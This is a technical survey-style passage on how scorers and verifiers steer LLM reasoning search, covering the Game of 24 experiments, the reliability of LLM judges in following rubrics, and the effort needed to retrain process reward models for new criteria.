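*More Effectively Searching Trees of Thought for Increased Reasoning Ability*, a Stanford student project by Salahi, Gurusankar and Edamadaka, compares a prompted, a trained and a perfect scorer on the Game of 24. Mixtral-8x7B proposed the steps. It often invented numbers or got the arithmetic wrong, so a program rejected steps that used unavailable numbers and calculated the results itself.

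The prompted scorer was Mixtral again, which gave the verdicts "sure", "likely" and "impossible". The trained scorer was a smaller model, Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to rate the numbers left after a step. The perfect scorer, or oracle, looked up those numbers in a database of all positions on a path to 24. The table gives the percentage of games solved, where width is the number of branches at each step.

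| Search | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, width 1 | 18 | 47 | 32 |
| Breadth-first, width 3 | 41 | 55 | 58 |
| Breadth-first, width 5 | 67 | 64 | 62 |
| MCTS, width 3 | 48 | 51 | 52 |
| MCTS, width 5 | 47 | 66 | 60 |

At width 1, the choice of scorer changed the result by 29 points. At width 5, the breadth-first results were within 5 points of each other, which could easily be chance on about 100 games. A game counted as solved if any branch reached 24, so every version had a perfect final check. With five branches, a good position could survive a poor rating and reach that check. This qualifies the formula's lesson, because extra computation increases the scorer's share when it adds candidates for each survivor, as in best-of-n, but reduces it when it adds survivors. The search rule matters too, since under MCTS the gap between the prompted and fine-tuned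 scorers was still 18 points at width 5.

At width 1, the oracle did worse than the fine-tuned scorer, which is surprising because the oracle is always right about whether a position can lead to 24. Some of the difference may be luck in what Mixtral proposed. But the oracle gives the same score to every position that can lead to 24, regardless of how likely Mixtral is to finish it. A scorer with graded ratings could favour the positions that are easier for Mixtral, and so be more useful to it than the oracle.

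Fine-tuning the scorer took 20 minutes on a single A10G GPU, using 906 positions that can reach 24 and 906 that can't. The team made the negative examples hard by changing one operation in a correct solution. For example, a correct solution from 1, 1, 11 and 11 starts by adding the ones, which leaves 2, 11 and 11. Multiplying them instead leaves 1, 11 and 11, which can't reach 24. The trained scorer was also about seven times faster than the prompted one, taking half a second per rating instead of three and a half.

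The comparison has a serious flaw, however, because the training positions came from all 1,362 games in the collection and the test used the 100 easiest of those games. The fine-tuned scorer had therefore probably seen many of the test positions with their labels, and could have memorized them instead of learning to judge new ones. Its 47 percent at width 1 shows how much a well-informed scorer helps a narrow search, but it is poor evidence that 1,812 examples are enough to train a scorer for unseen games.

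The oracle results don't have that problem, and they show how much the outcome still depends on the proposer. Even with flawless ratings and five branches, the search failed on more than a third of games that most human players find easy. For 9, 9, 11 and 12, a solution is 9 ÷ 9 + 11 + 12, but Mixtral never proposed a first step that left 24 reachable, so all three scorers had only dead ends to choose from. Results also depend on the proposer when the criteria are softer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, where only the judge has the rubric, larger beams improved the results in every setting but still didn't always beat the proposer's direct answer.

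## Does a prompted scorer follow the goal it is given?

Rewriting a scorer's prompt changes the search's goal only if the scorer applies the new criterion. It is reasonable to assume that it will for a calculation such as "can reach 36", but it can more easily fail on criteria such as "helpful" or "clearly explained". The scorer may misinterpret the criterion, interpret it correctly but be unable to tell which answers meet it, or ignore it and apply a different standard.

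### A rubric that only the scorer sees

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tests prompted judges on medical and scientific questions that have no single right answer. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. In the basic setup, the judge gives a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, and answer o to question x scores

r(x, o) = Σ wₖ zₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 otherwise. Undesirable features have negative weights. The denominator adds up only the positive weights, so an answer with every desirable feature and no undesirable one scores 1.

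Suppose a rubric for the jacket problem gives 5 points for reaching 66 dollars, 3 for explaining why the tax applies only to the reduced price, and −1 for repetition. One answer reaches 66, explains the tax explicitly and repeats itself, so it scores (5 + 3 − 1) / 8 = 0.875. Another reaches 66 without repetition but only implies the explanation. It scores 0.625 if the judge requires an explicit explanation and 1 if the judge accepts an implied one. The answer that best-of-n returns therefore depends on how strict the judge is.

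The study varied the judge's strictness by adding one instruction. The conservative version told the judge to count a requirement as met only if the answer showed it directly. The permissive version also allowed reasonable support from the answer as a whole, and the neutral version added nothing. The study counts getting the same judgment under all three versions as a strength, which it calls "decision-rule robustness". By this measure, ratings from 0 to 10 did better than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. This may be partly because a one-point change in a rating counts as a small disagreement, while a flipped verdict counts as a full one.

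This kind of robustness is not always good for someone who wants to steer a search by prompt. If an answer only implies the explanation, the verdict should change when the rule does, and a judge that keeps the same verdict has not followed an instruction. The measure doesn't separate these borderline cases from clear ones, where the verdict should stay the same.

The judges also wrote short critiques, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, the critique supported the verdict more often when the judge wrote the verdict first. A critique written after the verdict can't have shaped it, so agreement between them is poor evidence that the judge reached its verdict by applying the criterion.

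Judging all the criteria in one call saved computation but lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early or middle part of the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria significantly affected their scores in 58 of 60 tests, in one case by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. Adding a criterion can therefore change the scores on the existing ones.

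In the study's beam searches, only the judge saw the rubric, which it used to rate partial answers. GPT-OSS-120B graded the final answers against the same rubric, with these results out of 100:

| Proposer and subject | Judge | No search | 4 continuations, 1 kept | 8 continuations, 2 kept | 20 continuations, 5 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
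| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | Qwen3-30B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | GPT-OSS-20B | 36.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Qwen3-30B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | GPT-OSS-20B | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | Qwen3-30B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
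| Llama-3.1-8B, science | Qwen3-30B | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |

With the stronger judge and the widest beam, the small Qwen model's score on medicine nearly doubled. The proposer had no access to the rubric and its weights never changed, so the gain must have come from selection. A goal given only to the scorer can evidently steer a search. But the experiment doesn't change the goal. The rubrics describe good medical and scientific answers, which the proposer presumably already tended to write. A rubric that rewarded the shortest adequate answer would be a harder test for a wordy proposer.

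Direct generation still won 7 of the 24 comparisons, six of them with Llama on science. The judges could apply the rubrics well enough to finished answers. With the same questions, proposers and judges, best-of-n beat direct generation in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40, so the problem was in the step-by-step search. Choosing partial answers at random should do about as well as not searching, yet the narrowest beam lowered Llama's score by up to 14.6 points. The judges' ratings of partial answers may have been misleading, and judges in the JETTS benchmark had similar trouble. The search also stopped after 30 lines, which may have cut off some of Llama's longer answers.

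### Changing the criterion and keeping the answers

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of answers to questions about images. People compared each pair on several criteria, one at a time, and in 315 of 425 cases their preferred answer depended on the criterion. For example, one answer might explore more interpretations while the other is more concise. In these cases, a judge that follows the criterion it is given must also change its preferred answer when the criterion changes.

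The best of 25 models got every criterion right in 32.8 percent of open-ended cases and 53.2 percent of reasoning cases. A case has between three and four criteria on average, so if errors were independent, a judge could reach those results by getting about 72 and 83 percent of single judgements right. Guessing would get every criterion right in roughly one case in ten. Xiong and colleagues also made the test harder by discarding pairs on which three strong models agreed about overall quality. The judges did respond to the criterion they were given, but they often got at least one wrong in a case.

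Removing the criteria altogether changed the rankings little in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, once with five written criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5 percent of pairs and had the same top answer 87.1 percent of the time. The judges' preference for their own answers, a known bias, was also about as strong with the criteria as without them. The models may well have followed the criteria, which probably described what they would have rewarded anyway. A good result with a conventional rubric is therefore weak evidence that the judge is using the rubric.

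Reversing a criterion is a stricter test of whether a scorer follows it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, check medical answers against a criterion and then against its opposite. The verdict flipped for only 16.8 percent of answers from a Gemma model and 32.2 percent from a Llama model. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because an answer that never mentions surgery fails both "recommends surgery" and "advises against surgery".

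Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The verdict flipped as it should in only 37.7 percent of those pairs. Since the judge missed most changes to the answer as well as to the criterion, it was probably just bad at the task rather than applying its own standard.

### Changing the words and keeping the criterion

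A scorer should give the same verdicts when only the wording of its prompt changes. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using five versions of each judging prompt that human annotators rated as asking for much the same thing. They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models averaged 0.40 across the versions, whereas repeating one prompt five times gave 0.89 and people who worked from the different versions reached 0.80. The models were most consistent (0.69) when judging whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, and least consistent (0.26) when judging the overall quality of a reply in a dialogue.

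Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, found smaller effects. They gave 25 judges two wordings of each request and subtracted the disagreement each judge showed when an identical prompt was repeated. Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 percentage points when they judged factual accuracy, relevance or preference. Converting the coherence ratings to "high" or "low" cut the loss to 7 percentage points, and most of the disagreement on the full scale was between adjacent ratings. The two papers' results differ partly because κ subtracts chance agreement and because ratings have more chances to differ across five wordings than across two.

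A one-point change in score can alter which of two close candidates a search keeps. If someone edits a prompt to change the criterion and gets a different answer, they can't be sure the new criterion caused the difference, because the change in wording alone might have. To find out, they would also have to try a few rewordings of the old criterion.

### Misreading, inability and substitution

Misreading is easiest to see in the scoring scale. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers so that 1 meant "excellent" and left the criteria unchanged. When Gemma-4-31B rated summaries twice on the usual scale, it gave the same score 97.7 percent of the time. When one of the two ratings used the reversed scale and was converted back, the scores matched only 80.8 percent of the time. Reversal caused extra disagreement in 34 of the 35 combinations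 of seven judges and five benchmarks.

A judge that read the reversed scale the usual way would make a search keep its worst candidates. The test counts any difference in score, though, so the scores in many of these cases may differ by only one point. A simple remedy is to keep the usual direction or, as Kim and colleagues propose, average the scores from both directions.

Judges seem to understand some criteria, such as coherence, but can't apply them as experts do. In the tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, only 6 of 25 judges matched the human rating for coherence at least 40 percent of the time. The best judge matched it 45 percent of the time, and always answering "4" would have matched it 35 percent of the time. Exact matching is a harsh measure, since each human rating is a rounded average from three people, but the problem also appears in rankings. For marketing ideas, *Creativity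 Benchmark* (2025) found that the correlation between judges' rankings and those of human panels was typically 0.35 or less, where 1 would mean the same order.

A judge that can't assess the criterion may instead score something easier to assess. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2025) found that judges of mathematical answers tended to favour the generally better model even when its answer was wrong. Simple features such as parts of speech predicted 70 to 75 percent of their verdicts.

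Substitution in the strict sense means that the judge could apply the given criterion but applies another one. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) told judges to mark answers against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, no better than guessing. Across the judges, accuracy fell especially sharply on answers that matched the wrong reference, because the judges often rejected them.

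When the replacement reference agreed with the judge's own mistaken belief, accuracy hardly fell. The judges could therefore follow the instruction, but failed to when the reference conflicted with what they had learned. A firmer prompt reduced GPT-4o's accuracy loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Users may ordinarily want a judge to reject a false reference, but here the judges applied a standard from their weights instead of the one in the prompt.

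A model can also substitute its own standard when it combines criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how well a judge's scores on the separate criteria explain its overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes the measure as a regression with best-fitting weights and reports values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, 90 percent of the variation came from something other than the stated criteria, either an unstated standard or noise.

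Sometimes the prompt doesn't fully specify the goal, so the judge has to fill in the rest. If a rubric for travel plans lists price and comfort but not their relative importance, and one plan is cheaper while the other is more comfortable, the rubric doesn't determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found 577 verdicts that the rubric didn't support and that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Every one favoured the answer that passed more criteria, a rule that the test had banned. The weights in the rubric formula supply the missing priorities if a program adds up the verdicts. In the searches in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, however, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, so the model did the weighing.

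### Do stronger models follow criteria better?

Many of these judges are small or old, and most of the evidence suggests that stronger models do what the prompt asks when the criteria are explicit. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the science questions where GPT-4o lost 48.7. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on the same test, but the version trained to reason at length lost 13.8. When Kim and colleagues reversed the scale, GPT-5.4 lost at most about 4 points of agreement on four of the five benchmarks, but it lost 15.5 on the one with a ten-point scale. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6 points to rewording on coherence, while an older Gemini Flash lost 30.

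Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was more sensitive to scale reversal than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of five benchmarks. Newer models aren't always better either. Llama 4 Scout was the least stable of the 16 judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues could compare on all four tasks.

Subasic and colleagues argue that frontier models are still sensitive to wording, citing a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. Their figures measure how much the two models agreed with each other, not how stable either one is when the prompt changes, so the claim may be right but this comparison can't establish it. Even the strongest judges in these experiments are weaker than the best models now available, so the failure rates may overstate the problem for anyone building a search today.

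Better reasoning can't settle a trade-off that the prompt omits, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* points out, and capable models resolve it differently. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found ten reasoning models broadly trustworthy in aggregate, but more detailed prompts lowered judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

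*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a judge can change how candidates are ranked as well as how strictly they are scored, and that a newer judge isn't predictably stricter or more lenient. Best-of-n would select the same candidate if the new judge were equally stricter with all of them, but a change in ranking can alter the selection. A developer who upgrades the scorer so that it follows the prompt more faithfully may therefore change what the search selects, even if the prompt stays the same.

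## What does it take to give a trained verifier a new goal?

To give a trained verifier a new goal, developers define the new criterion, obtain labels for it, train the verifier on those labels, test it on unseen solutions, and load the new weights into the search. The training is routine, and most of the work goes into obtaining the labels. How much work that takes depends largely on whether a program can compute them.

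### Relabelling for 36

Salahi and colleagues trained their Game of 24 verifier on 1,812 positions, half of which can reach 24. Retraining it for a target of 36 starts with relabeling each position.

| Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Can they make 36? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 11, 11 | Yes, 2 + 11 + 11 | No | Positive becomes negative |
| 1, 3, 8 | Yes, 1 × 3 × 8 | No | Positive becomes negative |
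| 1, 11, 11 | No | No | Stays negative |
| 4, 4, 10 | Yes, 4 × (10 − 4) | Yes, 4 × 10 − 4 | Stays positive |
| 10, 13, 13 | No | Yes, 10 + 13 + 13 | Negative becomes positive |

The first three positions are examples from the team's data, and the last two can arise in the game 4, 9, 10 and 13.

A program can do the relabelling because the criterion is a short calculation. Three numbers form three pairs, and each pair combines in six ways, counting both orders of subtraction and division. The two numbers that remain also combine in six ways, so each position has at most 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 results to compare with 36. The 1,812 positions together have fewer than 200,000 results, which a computer can check in seconds.

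The old positions would still make a poor training set after relabeling. The positive examples were included because they lead to 24. Few of them are likely to lead to 36 as well, and only some of the old negatives would turn positive. The developer should therefore collect fresh positions on the way to 36. Salahi and colleagues took their solutions from a website, but a program could find the solutions for 36 by trying every combination.

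A verifier tested on games left out of its training may still have seen some of the test positions. For example, the position 1, 3, 8 can arise from both 1, 1, 3, 8 and 1, 3, 3, 5. To make the test positions new to the verifier, the developer also has to remove shared positions from the training set.

After about 20 minutes of fitting on one GPU, the developer can swap in the new verifier and change the search's final check to 36. Changing the target in the labelling program means editing one number, whereas the prompts for Tree of Thoughts needed edits in more than a dozen places. Retraining takes longer here than editing the prompts, but it leaves no old worked examples that contradict the new target.

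### Labels for "kind"

Nobody can write a similar program for "kind". Whether an explanation is kind depends on how a reader would take it, and there is no list of combinations to try. Counting friendly words would not measure this. The labels have to come from people, or from a model that imitates their judgement.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, carried out the whole procedure for a similar criterion, how engaging a mathematics solution is. They generated four solutions to each of 50 problems, and people labelled all 200 as engaging or not. They then used a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, as a judge and adjusted its instructions until its verdicts agreed with 75.8 percent of the human labels. To label a step, they ran eight rollouts from it and counted it as engaging if the judge approved more than four.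 The resulting 11,800 step labels required roughly 94,000 rollouts and as many verdicts.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these labels reached 92.5 percent accuracy. That figure presumably measures agreement with the judge's labels. The judge disagreed with people about one time in four, so a verifier can match its labels closely and still disagree with people.

Shen and colleagues then changed the verifier but kept the same proposer, Qwen2.5-7B. Without a verifier, 69 percent of its solutions were correct and 51 percent were engaging. With the engagement verifier, 70 percent were correct and 72 percent were engaging. With a verifier trained to predict correctness, 80 percent were correct and 46 percent were engaging. Changing the verifier's weights therefore redirected the search. However, a model judge also measured engagement in the test, so part of the 21-point gain may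 be agreement between the verifier and a judge like the one used to train it.

Similar criteria were harder to separate. Shen and colleagues trained one verifier on pairs of answers ranked for honesty and another on pairs ranked for truthfulness. The honesty verifier raised the truthfulness score to 0.338, slightly above the truthfulness verifier's 0.330.

Swapping verifiers can also require changes to the search rule. The correctness verifier was trained on values between 0 and 2, while the engagement verifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1. The difference in scale doesn't affect a search that keeps the highest-scoring step, but a fixed cutoff or a formula that combines scores with other quantities would need adjusting.

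### What labels cost

Most developers now have a model or a program produce the bulk of the labels. To label solutions for *VersaPRM*, a verifier for 14 subjects including law and history, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to find the first bad step in each one. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) used a planner, an ordinary program that finds the shortest sequence of actions to a goal, such as restacking blocks in a given order. Their labelling ran entirely on CPUs.

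| Criterion | Source of labels | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Can reach 24, in Salahi and colleagues | A program using published solutions | 1,812 positions |
| Engaging mathematics, in Shen and colleagues | People, then a judge adjusted to match them | 200 solutions, then 11,800 steps |
| Sound reasoning in 14 subjects, in Zeng and colleagues | A prompted model | 487,380 steps in 84,098 solutions |
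| Progress in planning problems, in Pisano and Navigli | A planner | 984,974 steps |
| Correct steps in mathematics, in PRM800K | People | About 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions |

At 30 seconds per step, one person would need about 6,700 hours to produce the PRM800K labels, or more than three years of full-time work. At two minutes per solution, the 200 engagement labels would take one working day.

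Human labels contain errors too. By one estimate, around 80 percent of the solutions in PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset, have correct labels. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of their automatic labels by hand and estimated about 75 percent. Their labelling model had written definitions of good and bad steps and the correct answer to each question. When they removed both, its agreement with their own verdicts fell from 83 to 7 percent on solutions it had previously passed. The experiment can't separate the effect of the definitions from that of the answers.

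The planner's labels are exact, and their criterion is easy to read. An action the rules forbid gets 0, one that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25, one that forces the plan to return to an earlier state gets 0.5, a valid detour gets 0.75, and a step on a shortest plan gets 1. A developer who didn't mind detours could change 0.75 to 1 and relabel almost a million steps automatically, but would still need to retrain the verifier.

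Adapting an existing verifier can take far fewer labels than building a new one. *GRAM* (2025) fine-tuned a general reward model for particular tasks. With 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, the model performed about as well as one trained on 92,000. Good summaries probably resemble what a general reward model already favours, so a criterion that conflicts with its training might need more labels.

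Small, carefully chosen datasets can also teach a verifier to judge correctness. *Athena* (2025) reports a verifier for problems with text and images, trained on 5,000 samples. Its developers kept only step labels on which a weak and a strong model agreed. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) starts with a trained verifier, selects the solutions that verifier is least certain about from a pool of more than a million, and has a strong reasoning model label only those. The resulting verifier scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a verifier finds the first wrong step.

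More data still helps. The verifier in *R-PRM* (2025) scored 52.6 on the same test after training on 12,800 samples and 65.2 after 285,000. A few thousand examples may be enough to give a verifier a new criterion, but it can need many more to apply that criterion accurately.

### Verifiers trained on mathematics in other subjects

A verifier moved from mathematics to law may have learned a narrower standard than correctness from its mathematical labels, even though correctness is the stated criterion for a good step in both fields.

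Zeng and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions. They generated 16 solutions per question and compared majority voting with voting weighted by the scores of a mathematics verifier from Qwen. The weighting added 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but about 0.3 in law, philosophy and biology. Their own verifier, trained on all 14 subjects, improved on majority voting in law by 7.9 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for the Qwen verifier.

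The variety of the new data mattered as well as the amount. Zeng and colleagues trained one verifier on only the mathematical part of their data and another on a random mixture of the same size. The verifier trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. A verifier built on a Qwen model specialised for mathematics benefited less from the new subjects than one built on Llama, probably because the Qwen model contained less knowledge of those subjects.

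Pisano and Navigli further trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest public mathematics verifier of its size, on planning problems. The table gives its F1 score for finding the first error.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Chemistry | 39.5 | 42.7 |
| Physics | 36.4 | 36.2 |
| Medicine | 23.5 | 26.7 |
| Biology | 22.8 | 29.6 |
| Logic | 19.0 | 24.0 |
| A type of planning problem left out of training | 17.3 | 90.3 |

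The verifier learned the new standard almost completely and kept its ability in mathematics, but its performance in medicine and biology improved only modestly. On another benchmark, its sensitivity score fell from 75.5 to 60.2 even though its overall score rose. Anyone who retrains a verifier should therefore test the abilities they want to keep as well as the new one.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) found weak transfer in the other direction. Training on 20,000 symbolic problems raised a verifier's mathematics F1 from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still low. The results in *GPRM* (2026) look better. Its 4-billion-parameter verifier scored 0.71 on mathematics, 0.67 on questions from many subjects, 0.65 on programming and 0.58 on graduate-level science. The drop on science may be due more to the questions than to weak transfer, because a 70-billion-parameter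 reward model also fell, from 0.79 on mathematics to 0.59 on the same science questions.

Step labels may not be worth collecting for a new subject. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers trained on step labels with verifiers trained on labels for whole solutions. Among verifiers that output only a score, step labels helped in mathematics but gave no advantage across 14 subjects. The most reliable verifier overall wrote out a check of the whole solution before giving its verdict. It took about 0.06 seconds per solution, over a hundred times as long as a score-only verifier.

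One reason is noise in the step labels. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the step labels in PRM800K, the step verifier that only outputs scores got much worse. Another reason is filtering. To train the step verifiers that write out their checks, the researchers kept only checks that agreed with the labels. This removed many long solutions, so the training data no longer resembled the solutions in the test. Labels for whole solutions also take less work to produce, because a developer needs only the correct answers.

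### When the proposer has the old goal too

A proposer trained on solutions that the old verifier helped find will tend to keep writing similar solutions even after developers install a new verifier.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, built this into their method, which improves a proposer and a verifier together. The verifier estimates a value v for each partial solution, starting from v₀ = 0. Its training targets follow the rule

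vₖ = max( vₖ₋₁ + (1 − vₖ₋₁)(1 − 2rₖ) / (mₖ + 1), 0 )

where rₖ is 0 if step k can lead to the right answer and 1 if it can't, and mₖ is the number of steps still needed. Three good steps that complete a solution raise the value to 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is bad, two steps are still needed and the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The verifier thus learns to reward progress towards the known answer.

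In each round, the current verifier guides a tree search, a program keeps the solutions with correct final answers, and the researchers fine-tune the proposer on those solutions. They then compute new values from the search trees and retrain the verifier for the next round.

After two rounds, Llama-3-8B answered 34.3 percent of competition problems correctly, up from 20.8 percent. Some of that gain may come from learning the format, because the untrained model reached 30.0 percent when its prompt contained worked examples. The verifier also seems to have contributed little, since a simpler method that trained on correct solutions without tree search reached 33.5 percent. With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 29.3 to 31.1 percent and then fell to 24.4, so the training did not always improve what the proposers wrote.

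Suppose a proposer has had this kind of training on the Game of 24, and its owner then installs a verifier for 36. As a made-up example, training for 24 might have cut the chance that a candidate reaches 36 from 10 percent to 1 percent. With a perfect verifier, best-of-16 would then succeed 15 percent of the time instead of 81 percent. Getting back to 81 percent would take about 168 candidates.

A prompted scorer causes the same problem if developers use it in training. Self-Rewarding, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, has the language model judge its own answers and then trains it on the ones it rates highly. Editing the judge's prompt afterwards changes later judgements but not the trained weights.

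Shen and colleagues also trained the proposer, Qwen2.5-7B, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and 7,930 pairs that a prompted judge had ranked for how well they taught. When the correctness verifier guided the search, 46 percent of the original proposer's solutions were engaging, compared with 86 percent of the trained proposer's. Both got 80 percent correct. The verifier rewarded only correctness, so the engaging style must have come from the proposer. Shen and colleagues wanted both qualities, but someone who now wanted terse solutions would have to work against that style.

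The simplest remedy is to go back to a copy of the proposer from before the training. If no copy exists, or the training also taught useful skills, the developer can run new rounds of search with the new verifier and fine-tune the proposer on the results. This takes considerably more work than retraining the verifier alone.

### Criteria that people can label but not state

Retraining has an advantage when people can recognise a quality but can't describe it. A teacher may reliably pick the kinder of two explanations without being able to say what makes it kinder. A verifier can learn from those choices as labels, without a written definition of kindness.

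Shen and colleagues came close to this with a tutoring program for Python. Students rated from 0 to 6 how much the tutor's approach had improved their understanding, and did not have to explain their ratings. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or more as engaging. But they then wrote instructions for GPT-4o, adjusted them on 80 examples, and had it label about 5,000 more, rather than training the verifier directly on the students' ratings.

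On 80 new examples, GPT-4o matched the students' ratings only 66 percent of the time. The students may have been inconsistent, or the instructions may have missed part of what the students valued. If the instructions missed something, the verifier could not learn it from GPT-4o's labels. Training directly on ratings avoids this problem but needs many more ratings.

Examples can sometimes be used to give a model a new goal without retraining it. A prompt can include a few labelled cases, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses a handful of them to steer a model's internal activity without changing its weights. Training, though, can use thousands of examples, which matters when the quality being judged is subtle or takes many forms.

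A criterion without a definition is also harder to check. When the goal is 36, anyone can settle a disputed score by doing the arithmetic. But labellers comparing explanations for kindness may have preferred kind ones or merely longer ones, and the verifier will learn whichever difference best predicts their choices. To find out which it learned, the developer has to show people new pairs in which the kinder explanation is shorter, and see whether the verifier's scores still match their choices.

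## What if the trained verifier reads its goal as text?

An ordinary classifier computes r(x, y), a score for answer y to problem x. Some newer verifiers compute S(P, x, y), where P is a written principle, so anyone who rewrites P can change the scores without changing the weights. For example, a developer can reward kindness by setting P to "prefer the kinder explanation", without retraining the verifier, if it can already apply that principle.

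A scorer's goal can be supplied as input or fixed in its weights, and either can be true of both prompted and trained scorers. A prompted judge may apply a standard fixed in its weights regardless of its prompt, while a trained verifier may follow a goal stated in a sentence it has never seen before. The names can also obscure whether a scorer is prompted or trained. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the training method of that name, uses the term "process reward model" for a prompted model that marks each step +1, 0 or −1.

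A verifier can take text as input and still ignore it, though. If the same text accompanied every training example, training did nothing to make the verifier's scores depend on that text. The agent in the maze had the same problem, since every door it encountered was red.

### One question for every solution

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to give their verdicts in words. Their verifier, GenRM, is a Gemma model fine-tuned on problems and solutions, each followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the right reply. Its score is the probability of "Yes":

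r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

where I is the question. A second version writes out a check of the solution first. For the grade-school training problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks with a reference solution in view, and the researchers kept those that reached the right verdict. In use, the verifier writes 32 checks and averages the probability of "Yes".

In one test problem, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, with 20 percent off for buying both. A solution applied the discount to 10 dollars, as if that were the price of the pair, and gave a total of 8 dollars. A classifier scored this solution 0.999, and the version that writes out its checks scored it 0.0015.

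When GenRM with the written check chose among Gemini's solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73 to 93.4 percent. It chose better than both a classifier and a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, even though Gemini is more capable than the Gemma models the verifier is built on. Without the written check, GenRM did about as well as the classifier or slightly better.

The question I is text, but it never varied in training. If a user replaced it with "Is the explanation short?", the model might still understand, but its training never rewarded it for answering a different question. Later verifiers were also trained on a fixed question. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains an outcome verifier on the same one, word for word.

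ThinkPRM, a verifier by Khalifa and colleagues that writes out its checks, was also trained only on mathematics labels. Text can still change how much checking it does. Adding a phrase such as "Let's verify again" makes it recheck its verdict, and with this extra checking it scored 15 F1 points higher on 200 hard problems than a classifier built on the same model. The prompted version of that model got worse once its checks passed 16,000 tokens.

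Khalifa and colleagues got a much better verifier by training on 65,000 written checks whose step verdicts matched the labels than by training on 128,000 selected only for the right final verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless obtains step verdicts using only outcome labels. Its model judges every step and then the whole solution, but training rewards only the final judgement. The idea is that a model will predict the outcome better if it tracks which steps are valid. The incentive to track them should weaken when faulty reasoning often reaches the right answer.

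### The same rubric in every prompt

DeepSeekMath-V2, the model by Shao and colleagues that writes and grades proofs, reads a much fuller statement of its goal. Under that statement, a complete proof scores 1, a generally correct proof with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. A proof that relies on a published result must also prove that result.

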